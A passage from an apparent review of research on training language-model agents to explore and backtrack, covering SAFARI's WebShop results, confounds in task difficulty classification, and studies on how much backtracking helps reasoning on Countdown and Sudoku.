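SAFARI first fine-tuned the student model briefly on these examples, then trained it to judge when exploring was worthwhile. This second stage compared the student's next action with the teacher's from the same state by running several continuations from each. If one action led to clearly better results, training made the student prefer it. Both stages helped with Llama-3.1-8B. The full method scored 0.72 on WebShop, compared with 0.63 without the second stage and 0.66 when the first stage used ordinary demonstrations. The best earlier method, IPR, scored 0.70. SAFARI's lead was larger on database queries (0.73 against 0.67).

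Guan and colleagues report that exploration helped most on hard tasks, where the average score rose from 0.23 to 0.45, while on easy tasks it fell from 1.00 to 0.89. It makes sense that exploring further is wasteful when the first result is good enough, but part of this pattern would appear even if the two agents were equally good, because the tasks were classified by IPR's own scores. Easy tasks were those on which IPR had scored a perfect 1, so SAFARI could not improve on them, and tasks on which IPR had been unlucky counted as hard. Classifying tasks by a third agent's scores would be a fairer test.

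SAFARI also explored most in its lowest-scoring runs. Its exploration, measured from 0 to 1 as information gathered beyond what the task required, averaged 0.11 in runs with a perfect score and 0.43 in runs scoring below 0.5. Exploration may not have caused the failures, since an agent that can't find a suitable product has more reason to keep looking.

### How much backtracking to train in written reasoning

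In studies of written reasoning, it is also hard to interpret how often a model backtracks. Long answers leave more room for backtracking, so *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares answers of similar length. Wrong answers to maths problems usually contained more backtracks than correct ones. For instance, R1-32B's answers of up to 5,000 tokens averaged 74 backtracks when wrong and 29 when correct. The larger R1-670B showed the reverse at that length, averaging 27 backtracks in wrong answers and 58 in correct ones.

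Training experiments give better evidence because researchers can control the amount of backtracking. Cai and colleagues varied the number of backtracks in the example solutions used before reinforcement learning. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 38.9% of problems after examples without backtracks and 69.7% after examples with one. It solved 60.8% after examples with two and 32.4% after examples with three, which was lower than with none. On Sudoku, the same model solved 28.9% after examples with five backtracks but none after examples with one or ten. Such abrupt changes suggest that training was unstable, so the best number of backtracks for one model may not suit another.

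Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, found that backtracking within one long answer did worse than writing several separate answers on Countdown but better on Sudoku. They also found that training on fixed records of a search can lock a model into an inefficient way of searching. An agent trained on recorded rollbacks could likewise get locked into going back too often or too far, if the records come from a system that did so.
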